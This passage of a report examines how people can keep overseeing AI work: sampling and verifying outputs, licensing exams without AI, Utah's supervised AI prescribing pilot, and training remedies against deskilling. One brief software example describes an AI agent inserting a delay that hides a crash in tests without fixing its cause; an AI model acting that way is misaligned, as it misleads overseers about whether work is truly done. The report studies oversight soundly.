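One reply is that an overseer doesn't have to trust an assistant whose help she can verify. The judge in the worked debate didn't have to trust either debater, because she could read the invoice number herself. A proof checker almost completely stops the regress, but Lean itself has had a bug that could let an invalid proof through. Asher's audit of the Fermat proof is somewhere in between. One AI agent compared the Lean code with the published papers, and a second looked for mistakes in the first agent's report. For each comparison, the audit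 gives the numbered result and the page in the paper, so a mathematician can look up any she doubts.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* puts this reply in numerical form. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 20 and 10 percent, a false claim survives one check at most 30 percent of the time and five independent checks at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If someone with less training carries out half of the checks wrongly, the limit for five checks rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Repeating checks makes up for some missing skill, but less than this calculation implies, because a person who misunderstands the subject will probably make the same mistake each time.

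The second half of the objection, about the expert answers, is harder to meet because experts' own answers have started to fail as a standard. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, recounts how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems with solutions by leading physicists. Each problem would take such a physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90 percent right. When Raju and his colleague showed it the official solutions to the problems it had missed, its responses identified subtle errors in the physicists' work, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, describes a larger audit in which Yale physicists regraded leading physics tests and found that faulty questions and answers had made models look much weaker than they were.

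Experts were still needed to confirm that Astra was right. The physicists had missed the errors, but they recognised their mistakes when they read Astra's corrections. Researchers working on scalable oversight hope that people can use AI in this way to judge errors they failed to find themselves. A layperson reading the same corrections would have had to trust that they were right.

Another reply is that validation takes only a sample. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, a company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong, because at a higher error rate they would find no errors less than 5 percent of the time. A handful of people could do this in a few weeks, however many outputs the AI produces. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong, they would need to examine about 30,000. The calculation also assumes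 that the experts catch every error. If they catch half, finding no errors in 300 outputs rules out only error rates above 2 percent. The company cannot tell how many errors the experts miss unless it also tests them, perhaps with planted errors.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is relevant to whether an AI judge could replace the sample. It studies a system that accepts an automated verdict when the judge is confident and passes the rest on. This saves effort, but the automated judges were sometimes confidently wrong, and the paper advises against letting any of them decide important matters alone.

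When no expert can do a task, researchers have no expert answers to check results against, so they have to extrapolate from easier tasks. They can also wait for outcomes, such as whether a drug works as predicted, but that may be too late when deciding whether to release a new AI system.

### Does the need for experts vanish, shrink or move?

People have much less to oversee where a computer can check the work, and their remaining task is mostly to decide what it should check. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) builds a proposal on this, arguing that a reviewer who can't judge every change an AI makes to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts behind the changes, which are short, stable and far fewer. The paper offers this as opinion, and the CLEVER audit suggests that short documents can be wrong too. The paper also argues that people should keep the authority to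 make such decisions even when an AI predicts the consequences better, because a project's owners answer for the costs and risks. That would preserve a job for people, but the argument doesn't show that they would do it well.

In law, medicine and safety research, where computers can't check most of the work, the need for expert reviewers shrinks much less. AI critics can help a competent reviewer cover more ground, and debate can bring out facts she hadn't seen, but there is no good evidence yet that either makes an untrained person a reliable judge of work she doesn't understand. Premise 5 is therefore partly false, and we should expect a different kind of shortage. An occupation might need a tenth as many reviewers, but each would do what senior people do now, such as writing a stronger test for Yang–Mills theory. The members of that committee learned to do this over careers that included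 many calculations of the kind AI now does for less than three dollars a problem.

Better tools don't guarantee more oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight, which includes expertise and monitoring tools, from the oversight it actually carries out, and notes that cost or negligence can keep actual oversight well below capacity. For example, a company whose reviewers become ten times as productive could employ a tenth as many of them instead of checking more work.

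## How can licensing bodies certify competence without AI?

A company needs to know that its reviewers can do the job, and a good work record may not show this if AI did much of the work. Medicine, law and accountancy already have exams that could separate people who can judge work from people who only appear able to. These exams still don't allow AI, but most professions never test unaided skill again after somebody qualifies. Aviation comes closest to requiring professionals to pass tests both with automation and without it.

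### What a licence promises

A licence is legal permission to practise and a sign to the public that the holder is at least adequately competent. No exam can cover everything a lawyer will do in a forty-year career, so the licensing body has to infer from her answers to a sample of questions how well she would serve real clients. An exam is valid if its scores support that inference.

Licensing bodies therefore study what practitioners do. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes exams for most American states, based its new bar exam on its own nationwide study of what lawyers do in their first three years. NBME, which runs the American medical licensing exam with the state medical boards, is surveying doctors for the same purpose. Its *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026) gives the growing use of AI in clinical work as one reason.

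AI makes it harder to infer competence from an exam score, whether or not the exam allows it. If new lawyers always draft with AI, their scores without it may be a poor guide to how well they will serve clients. When an exam does allow AI, a high score may reflect only the quality of the software.

Basing exams on surveys of current practice could also remove the skills that oversight needs. In the medical survey, doctors report how often they perform each activity and how critical it is. If examiners gave most weight to frequency, a skill that AI had taken over would gradually drop out of the exam, and medical schools would have less reason to teach it. Bainbridge's operators rarely took manual control, but they needed the skill badly when they did. The ratings of criticality should protect such skills if doctors consider what happens when the AI fails.

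### Lessons from the calculator

Schools had a similar argument when pocket calculators became cheap. Some people feared that pupils would never learn arithmetic, while others saw no point in testing long division that nobody would do by hand again. Many exam boards compromised, but examiners still hadn't settled the question half a century after the calculator appeared. In England, the mathematics GCSE, which pupils take at about 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with one. The SAT, an American university entrance test, added a section without calculators in 2016, but its digital version allows them throughout.

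The case for an unaided exam is that professionals sometimes have to work without the tool and need some skill of their own to notice when its answer is absurd. Others may argue for allowing the tool because nobody should fail for lacking a skill the job doesn't require. This second argument doesn't depend on AI, and critics of closed-book exams have already made it. Above the Law (2024), a legal news site, objected that a lawyer who advised a client from memory, without research, would be closer to malpractice than to competence. *ABIM leadership still focused on 10-year exams*, in Becker's ASC Review, reported a similar complaint from American gastroenterologists that closed-book tests do not reflect medicine in the digital age.

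The calculator is only a partial guide to how exams should treat AI, because it carries out a step that the pupil has chosen. A question about the height of a tower still tests whether she knows to use trigonometry, whereas an AI can answer the whole question. On an exam made of the hard cases in the Microsoft study, a candidate who copied the AI's answers would outscore most doctors who worked out their own. AI also makes mistakes, which calculators hardly ever do, so an exam that allows AI can test whether the candidate notices them. Exams that allowed calculators didn't need to test this.

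### What the rules were in late 2026

None of the professions below, apart from aviation, tests how well candidates work with the machine that does part of their job.

| Profession | Is AI or automation allowed in the entry exam? | How is competence checked later? |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors (basic licence) | No | No routine exam |
| US specialists in internal medicine | No | Questions every quarter, or an exam every ten years |
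| UK doctors | No | Yearly appraisals and a review, usually every five years, but no exam |
| US lawyers | No, but the exam supplies some legal texts | Courses in most states, no exam |
| Members of ACCA, a global accountancy body | No | Yearly professional development, no exam |
| US engineers | No, but candidates get a reference handbook and may use approved calculators | Courses in most states, no exam |
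| Airline pilots | Yes, for part of the test | Simulator checks at least once a year |

American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. Its misconduct rules (USMLE, 2025) don't mention AI, but they forbid unauthorized equipment, and candidates may not have any electronic devices in the secure testing areas. From 2028 the three exams will run on a total of only 45 days a year to make them more secure, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026). But a doctor normally can't retake a step she has passed, so her licence may rest for forty years on exams she took in her twenties.

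Specialists also hold a certificate from a specialty board, and these boards have moved away from unaided testing. ABMS (2025), their umbrella body, reports that its members have replaced secure exams taken on a single occasion with assessments split into modules or spread over several years. In internal medicine, a doctor can answer 30 timed questions a quarter for five years, from anywhere and using any resource except another person, according to CancerNetwork's *What Do American Board of Internal Medicine Recertification Exams Measure?*. About 80 percent choose this over the ten-year exam, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*.

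Frequent questions suit a profession whose knowledge changes quickly, but they don't test unaided skill if doctors can look everything up. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) lets doctors use electronic resources much as they would at work, but its guidance on keeping the questions secret warns them not to copy a whole question into an AI tool. The board has temporarily suspended some doctors for breaking its rules, and the worst offenders must take a supervised exam instead. A doctor who described the case to a chatbot in her own words would be harder to catch, and her score would be just as poor a measure of what she can do alone.

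Some boards have begun to think about AI, mostly in their own procedures. The American Board of Radiology set limits on how its staff may use AI but treated software that might replace radiologists' work as out of scope, according to its *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*. This omission is surprising because AI already reads images in radiology. Emergency medicine has gone further by designing a new certifying exam to assess more than medical knowledge, which ICE Blog's *More human, less machine* (2025) connects to the rise of AI.

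The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, relies on appraisals of their ordinary work. If AI did part of that work, appraisers would judge the doctor and the software together.

The new American bar exam, which candidates first took in July 2026, currently supplies legal resources for questions on family law and trusts, but candidates must answer questions on the core subjects from memory. Family law becomes a core subject in July 2028. The exam is partly assisted, but printed statutes don't contain wrong advice as AI output can, and candidates don't have to pass the unaided questions separately.

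ACCA has made the clearest change. It introduced exams at home during the pandemic, but since March 2026 it has required candidates to sit them at a centre unless their country has none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives only "technology" and security as reasons. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that the growth of AI tools had brought cheating to what ACCA called a "tipping point". Most candidates already used centres, but the change is expensive for some who didn't. One told PQ Magazine of a 280-mile round trip to sit an exam.

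Airline pilot licensing comes closest to having a separate standard for unaided skill. European licence checks require pilots to fly an approach by hand with one engine shut down, and a pilot who fails it must retake it, however well they managed the autopilot. In medicine, such a standard is still only a proposal. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, recommends setting minimum levels of unaided skill and running exercises in which trainees lose access to their AI. Verdonk works for the French armed forces and is thinking partly of military and disaster medicine, where AI may be unavailable.

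### A two-part exam

With a two-part exam, a licensing body would not have to choose between the two arguments about validity. Suppose radiologists read 100 scans alone, then another 100 with an AI that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Examiners would give every candidate the same recorded AI answers, including real mistakes, so that nobody gained from a better product. The results of four invented candidates show why the assisted part needs more than one score.

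| Candidate | Unaided part | Correct when the AI was right (of 80) | Correct when the AI was wrong (of 20) | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always follows the AI | 45% | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Ben ignores the AI | 75% | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| Chloe is skilled and uses it well | 75% | 76 | 14 | 90% |
| Dev is weak alone but checks well | 50% | 74 | 13 | 87% |

Ana's total is higher than Ben's although she contributes nothing, so an examiner who looked only at the total would be certifying the AI's competence rather than hers. The unaided score shows what a candidate can do if the system fails and whether her opinion is useful as an independent check. The score on cases the AI gets wrong measures resistance to automation bias. The score on cases it gets right matters too, because a radiologist who rejects good advice, as Ben does, also harms patients.

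Suppose that to pass, candidates must score at least 65 percent unaided, keep at least 72 of the 80 correct answers and fix at least 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Only Chloe passes. Dev fails the unaided part but would be a useful reviewer. If many candidates were like him, premise 1 of the pipeline argument would be weaker than it looks, and a board might offer a restricted licence to review AI work. If hardly any were, the unaided exam would be a good test of oversight by itself. A licensing body can't know which is true until it has given both parts to the same people.

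Examiners usually set pass marks by asking a panel of experts what share of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly. The NCBE ran a national study of this kind for the bar exam, and each state chooses its own pass mark. A later panel that had trained with AI might expect less of candidates working without it. To notice if the standard slips, boards could give the part of the exam taken without AI to specialists who trained before AI now, and keep some of the questions secret for reuse.

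Twenty AI errors are also too few to measure a candidate's skill precisely. If the pass mark is 12, a candidate who typically corrects 70 percent of the AI's errors has about an 11 percent chance of failing, and one who typically corrects only half has a 25 percent chance of passing. With 60 errors and a pass mark of 36, those risks fall to about 4 and 8 percent. But 60 errors in 100 scans would teach candidates to distrust all of the AI's answers, and even 20 in 100 is far more than a good product makes.

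Spreading the test over several years would help. If one in ten of the 600 questions in the internal medicine programme came with wrong AI advice, each doctor would see 60 errors over five years. Candidates would need to see the correct answer afterwards, or they could learn the AI's errors from the exam. They would also have to answer under supervision, because at home they could ask a second AI to check the advice.

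The cost would be noticeable but not prohibitive. If 20,000 candidates a year each need an extra half-day at a test centre, at $150 a seat, and the board replaces 300 cases a year at $2,000 each, the total is $3.6 million, or $180 per candidate. Half a day of each candidate's time, valued at $800 a day, adds another $400, which is more than the exam itself. The cases may be the hardest part to economise on. NBME reports that AI-written first drafts of questions save its authors time, but one committee's co-chair finds that questions needing several layers of decisions are easier to write from scratch. The radiology board forbids all AI-generated exam content.

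### How often should professionals be tested again?

Passing a test once doesn't show that someone will keep the skill, and there is little evidence on how often to retest. The pilots in the 1971 experiment forgot procedures within four months but kept their control movements, and the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI. The right interval between tests therefore probably differs between skills. Neither study measured how fast a doctor or lawyer loses the ability to judge an AI's work.

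ABIM has argued that patients of board-certified doctors do better, according to Fierce Healthcare. Even if certification is the cause, that difference doesn't show whether a five-year interval is better than a ten-year one.

The interval between exams could matter a good deal. Suppose a doctor scores 80 on the unaided part, the pass mark is 70, and she loses four points a year because AI does most of her work. She would fall below the standard after two and a half years. An annual exam would detect this six months later, but a ten-year exam would miss it for seven and a half years. If she lost only half a point a year, she would still score 75 after ten years, so a ten-year exam would be enough.

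A board could retest a random sample of its members after one, two and four years, measure how much skill they had lost, and use the results to set the interval between tests. The sample should be random because volunteers would probably be the people who had kept in practice. Whatever the results, short tests every few months might be better than a long one every few years, because preparing for and taking them gives members some practice.

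No exam would catch a doctor who becomes less attentive when she has AI at work, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, because she will concentrate when she knows she is being tested. Hospitals could check for this by slipping old scans with known diagnoses and wrong AI readings into radiologists' ordinary work. A mistake on these scans would harm nobody.

### Utah puts an AI under supervision

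Utah has begun to treat an AI somewhat like a junior doctor. In October 2026 the state started a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. The app rates how severe the acne is from photographs of the patient's face (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can prescribe only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, and it passes severe cases to a person.

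Physicians check less as the Utah pilot goes on. The account of the stages in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), apparently based on the company's announcement, differs from the one in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | News report | State office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
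| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians review at least 10 percent each month |

The state's version describes its rules for this type of pilot program, which may explain some of the differences. Under those rules, the AI gains more independence in the second stage only if physicians have agreed with at least 95 percent of its decisions over hundreds of cases and it has not missed a single "hard stop", a reason to refuse treatment, such as pregnancy. After a serious failure, a physician must again approve every prescription.

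Hospitals give new doctors more freedom in much the same way. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, lists a physician's licence as one long-term model for AI, with federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought an earlier Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions already amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

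In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement for the repeat-prescription pilot only after the state signed it, and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state's AI office.

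A small pilot can't show much about rare dangers, even with thresholds that sound strict. If 5 of the first 100 patients had a reason for refusal and the AI caught all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If it caught all 15 such patients among 300, the rate could still be as high as 18 percent. The state could get a much better estimate by running hundreds of invented patients with reasons for refusal through the app, and it plans to have independent auditors stress-test the safeguards.

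Agreement with physicians is also an ambiguous measure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, but automation bias may have raised that figure if they saw the recommendations before deciding. For the earlier pilot, the state made a more useful comparison and found that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

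A company can replace its AI model overnight with one that hasn't passed any assessment, whereas a doctor changes slowly. It would therefore make sense for an AI's licence, unlike a doctor's, to require repeating the supervised stage after any substantial update, even if the old model had passed recently.

A licensed physician's name still goes on every prescription, and the company must carry insurance or cover claims itself. The final stage depends on physicians who can recognise a bad acne prescription in a monthly sample, a skill they learned by treating patients themselves. The state's listed safeguards measure how well the AI agrees with these physicians, but none tests the physicians.

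## What keeps novices practising, and does it work?

The physicians who check the AI's prescriptions in Utah will need successors, who will also need some kind of practice. Teachers and employers have proposed many ways to preserve practice, but researchers have measured the effect on later unaided skill for only a few. The best evidence is for AI tutors that give hints instead of answers, and it mainly shows that hints prevent harm to that skill. Several of the untested remedies are cheap enough to be worth trying anyway.

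### Tutors that give hints

A hint-giving tutor asks what the learner has tried and suggests a next step, but doesn't give the solution. In the Turkish school trial, hints seem to have prevented the loss that followed when the chatbot gave answers. *StudentBench* (2026) found that adults preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance test, improved as much with AI tutors as with human ones. But they were tested immediately afterwards and no group practised alone, so the result doesn't show how much either kind of tutor added.

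Beginners sometimes need more than a hint. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students' odds of revising their work were about three times as high after direct instructions as after prompts that only asked them to reflect.

Learners can also get the answer elsewhere. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) describes building a chatbot to question students in a physics class of about fifteen. It worked very well for students willing to engage, but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's impression, without systematic data.

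Another approach is to leave the answers available and tell learners how they are using the assistant. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 adults practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full solution only on request. After each problem, some of them read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in their own understanding.

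People who got these notes asked for fewer full solutions and answered about 66 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for the other AI users. The evidence for this gain is borderline, because Maier and colleagues had planned to test only for an improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People without AI got 65 percent, so the notes, like the hints in Turkey, seem to have helped AI users do about as well as those who practised without it.

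Maier and colleagues also tried giving more points for correct answers reached with less help. People then used the assistant less but did no better on the test. The points were worth no money, so a bonus or a grade might work better. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that rewarding independence will produce learning.

### Withholding AI until a stage is passed

In Engelhardt's framework for teaching computational physics, students start without AI. The framework lists five things that anyone using a computational method must do: understand its inputs and outputs, know roughly how it works, know the vocabulary, judge whether the results make sense, and operate the tool. AI agents mainly change the last, because they write the code. Students therefore write a short simulation by hand and pass a quiz without AI before they give such work to an agent. After that, they predict each result before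 the agent runs anything and check it afterwards.

In one exercise, students watch a fifteen-line program fail. The program uses Euler's method, which moves a simulation forward in small steps of time, and it fails when the steps are too large. For example, it might simulate a weight on a frictionless spring that takes 6.3 seconds to bounce up and down once. The energy should stay constant, but with steps of a tenth of a second it nearly triples in ten simulated seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it grows by only about 11 percent. A student who has seen this knows to check an agent's simulation by seeing whether the energy stays constant and whether shorter steps change the answer.

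Engelhardt calls it the framework's "central untested assumption" that such a brief period of hand-coding is enough, and notes that pilots lost skill despite far more practice.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to testing delay. In a university course on mathematical proof, 75 randomly chosen students got an AI chatbot earlier than the other 78. While only they had it, they scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, their scores were 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This weakly favours withholding the chatbot at first, but doesn't establish that doing so helps. Sixteen of the 75 never used the chatbot, which would have reduced any measured harm.

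Delaying access to AI can also reduce learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, a single study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. It therefore seems sensible to keep the period without AI short and tie it to a specific skill, as Engelhardt's quizzes do, until there is evidence that a longer period works better.

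### Work without AI, and simulators

Aviation has the longest experience with both of these. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, ask what medicine could copy. They propose that:

- doctors do a minimum number of cases without AI, which also gives the hospital a baseline for noticing when the doctor or the AI gets worse;
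- trainees perhaps have no AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence;
- everyone who uses AI learns how it works in outline and where it tends to fail;
- doctors rehearse simulated cases in which the AI is wrong, and hospitals sometimes switch it off without warning;
- a doctor who no longer understands what the system is doing reduces its role step by step, as pilots do with an autopilot.

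Parts of medicine already do something similar. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly measures how accurately its staff grade images, and some eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery.

Ong and colleagues offer no trial data and don't say how many unaided cases would be enough. The best support comes from the airline studies, which linked recent practice to better flying by hand but covered only pilots who already had the skill. Scheduled work without AI is therefore a better-supported remedy for deskilling than for never-skilling.

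Simulators let people practise situations that are rare or dangerous. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in them every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The same 16 hours a year would take up less than 1 percent of a doctor's working time, although the equipment and instructors cost extra. The pooled trials of AI-guided simulator training suggested that people can learn procedures this way, but did not test whether simulators make up for practice lost to AI. The content of the training also matters, since rehearsing puzzling instrument readings did not visibly help Casner's pilots.

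AI may make some simulators much cheaper. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used a language model to play the patient. The model answered only what the doctor asked and did not volunteer a diagnosis. The study measured how often doctors submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong AI suggestion, but a teaching hospital could use the same set-up for practice. The simulated patient can report what an examination would find, but trainees can't use it to learn how an enlarged liver feels.

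### Answering before the AI does

*Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides from the American hospital group Ochsner, uses the term "commit-then-consult" for the rule that a trainee states her own diagnosis before she opens the AI. Nguyen's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* argues that judgement begins to form in this first, often clumsy attempt, and that trainees who skip it learn to edit explanations but not to build them.

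That fits what psychologists know about effortful practice, but there is little direct evidence. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt questions with an AI's help before being taught the material, then followed them for seven weeks. How much they retained depended on how they practised afterwards. Because everyone started with an attempt, the trial can't isolate the effect of that attempt.

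The rule that people answer before seeing the AI's opinion can make their decisions worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, those who saw it after forming their own scored 82 percent, and those without AI scored 75 percent. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better, perhaps because the others held on to their own weaker answers. Answering first may therefore be somewhat worse for patients, though overall it lowered scores much less than having no AI did. The trial did not measure whether either group diagnosed better without AI afterwards.

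### Exercises with planted errors

A teacher can give trainees AI work that contains known mistakes and grade the trainees on which ones they find. In Engelhardt's quizzes, the simulation might have a force pointing the wrong way or time steps ten times too long. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg propose a similar exercise for medical trainees in *From authoring to editing* (2026), using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The trainee corrects a draft with planted errors, estimates how many she caught and then sees the true number. Some of the errors should be omissions, which are the most common fault in these notes and are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

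In a study that Abdulnour and colleagues cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases. Neither Engelhardt nor Raka and colleagues have shown that these exercises make people better at catching errors in real work. Engelhardt worries that students might learn to perform checks as a ritual.

How teachers measure success also matters. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) recommends testing whether people can predict when a model will fail, instead of scoring their combined performance with the AI.

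Writing convincing errors takes the most effort and requires an expert. Engelhardt now finds many of them in real sessions with AI agents. A teacher would have to keep replacing the errors, since an exercise built on last year's mistakes may teach people to look for faults that newer models no longer have.

### DEFT-AI with one patient

DEFT-AI, a supervision method from Abdulnour and colleagues, is a structured conversation between a senior doctor and a trainee who has used AI. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI.

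Suppose a resident sees a 60-year-old man with sudden chest pain. She asks a chatbot for the likely diagnosis, and it suggests a heart attack. She hasn't told it that the pain feels like tearing and goes through to his back, or that his blood pressure differs between his arms. These signs suggest a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, in which case the blood thinners doctors give for a heart attack could kill him. Her supervisor would order a scan at once and talk with her afterwards.

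1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks the resident to explain her own reasoning, then asks which tool she used, what she typed and how the answer affected her thinking. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* suggests a useful question for this point: "What might you have left out, and why?"
2. Evidence: the resident lists what supports a heart attack and what counts against it, and explains how she checked the AI's answer. She should notice that a heart attack doesn't easily explain the difference in blood pressure.
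3. Feedback: she says what she thinks she missed before the supervisor comments. She may realise that she stopped looking once the chatbot had offered something plausible.
4. Teaching: the supervisor explains how to tell a torn aorta from a heart attack, and how facts missing from a prompt can distort the answer.
5. Recommendation: in dangerous or uncertain cases, she should make the diagnosis herself and give the AI limited tasks. In routine, low-risk work she can go back and forth with it throughout.

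In *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology already recommends the method to doctors who train specialists. Ochsner's slides reduce it to three questions about what the trainee asked, how she verified the answer and how it changed her thinking. The slides describe the method as free, but at the three minutes they allow per patient, twelve patients take 36 minutes of a senior doctor's morning.

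Abdulnour and colleagues built DEFT-AI from earlier research on teaching and did not test whether it improves trainees' unaided skill. It starts after the trainee has consulted the AI, so it works best alongside a rule that she gives her own answer before consulting it. It also needs a supervisor who would recognise a torn aorta, so it can't replace experts who are already missing.

### Preceptors for programmers

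In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman of Microsoft propose a similar role in software. According to LeadDev, they took the idea from the preceptor programme in which Hanselman's wife trained as a nurse. An experienced engineer, the preceptor, would teach three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. The juniors' coding assistant would ask questions before writing any code, and the preceptor could read the chat logs to find gaps in the juniors' knowledge.

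One of their examples shows why a junior might need this. A program was crashing because two of its parts ran in an unpredictable order, and an AI agent responded by inserting a short delay. The delay could stop the crash from appearing in tests without fixing its cause. A junior might accept the delay, but a preceptor could ask her why it should help.

Most of the cost is seniors' time. Russinovich and Hanselman put the usual ratio at about ten juniors for each technical lead, so their scheme needs two to three times as many seniors per junior. If a preceptor who costs $300,000 a year spends half her time teaching four juniors, her teaching costs $37,500 a year per junior.

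This is a proposal, and InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) calls it an opinion piece. The general idea has some support, since young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code. Reading chat logs may backfire, because a junior who knows her preceptor reads them may take her most basic questions to another chatbot.

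The blog emptysqua.re objects that a company which trains juniors will probably lose out to one that hires only seniors. Subsidies or levies could reduce that disadvantage, but a mentoring scheme alone can't remove it. Some employers nevertheless think training is in their interest. Venables (2026), in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, describes two professional-services firms that were automating junior work. One knew about the risk to its supply of experts and did little, while the other saw it as almost existential and started new kinds of apprenticeship. Venables forecasts that only the second will avoid a severe shortage in three to five years.

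### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well researchers have tested their effect on later unaided skill. Ranking by cost as well would change the order.

| Remedy | Status | Evidence on later unaided skill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-giving tutors | Tested | Large school trial found no detectable loss compared with no AI | Learners can go elsewhere for answers |
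| Feedback on one's own AI use | Tested | Small, borderline gain over other AI users on the same day | Someone must record how people use AI |
| Withholding AI at first | Tested briefly | No clear difference in one course | Lower homework scores, perhaps less learning |
| Simulators | Partly tested | People learn from them, but perhaps not enough to replace practice lost to AI | Equipment and instructors |
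| Scheduled work without AI | Indirect evidence | Pilots with recent practice flew better by hand | Slower work |
| Seniors paid to teach | Indirect evidence | Engineers who sat near seniors later wrote better code | Senior time |
| Answering before the AI | Proposed | Trials measured work done with AI | Possibly worse decisions |
| Planted errors | Proposed | None yet for the exercises described here | Expert time to write them |
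| DEFT-AI | Proposed | None yet | About three minutes a patient |

A hospital or firm with little money could reasonably start with the rule about answering first, near the bottom of the table. It costs almost nothing to introduce, and people can drop it if a trial shows it doesn't help.

### Lost output, evasion and harm to patients

Practice without AI takes time, and trainees may lose more of it than anyone else. In a study of 8,581 clinicians that Raka and colleagues cite, AI scribes saved the average user 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time but saved resident doctors 94. A resident who stopped using the scribe altogether would lose all 94 minutes, while one who wrote her own notes one day in five would lose an average of 19 minutes a day. Her supervisor could reduce the loss further by having her write notes only for the consultations she would learn most from.

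Evasion is harder to deal with. Engelhardt says a ban on AI outside class "is not a policy; it is a wish", and instead allows AI in project work but makes students defend the result in person. Software first removes the comments from the student's code so that she can't read aloud the explanations an AI will have written there. She then spends up to ten minutes explaining passages the teacher picks and answering questions such as which graphs would change if the mass doubled. She could rehearse with a chatbot beforehand, but rehearsing until she can answer unexpected questions would probably teach her the material.

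These conversations take about 28 hours a semester for 15 students and 11 assignments, and would take 550 hours for 300 students. Engelhardt has tried an informal version in classes of three and five, and the full version started only in autumn 2026.

The objection about harm has some force, since clinicians without AI scored ten points lower than those who saw its opinion first. But a trainee can practise without AI where no patient depends on her answer, using simulated cases or old scans with confirmed diagnoses, so she can also check whether she was right. A law firm could have a junior draft a contract from a closed file and compare it with the one the partner sent. A bank could give an analyst a company's accounts from five years ago, with the name removed, and then show her what happened to the company. This work brings in no revenue, so the employer has to budget for it as training.

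Double reading lets trainees practise on current patients. The trainee reads a scan and records her findings, the AI reads it separately, and a qualified radiologist settles any differences before the report goes out. The patient benefits from the AI, and the trainee finds out what she missed. This takes extra time, and the trainee may try less hard if she knows someone will correct her, so the radiologist should keep a record of her unaided answers. Double reading doesn't suit emergencies such as a stroke, where doctors need the AI's findings at once. In those cases, another trainee who hasn't seen the result can read the scan the next day.
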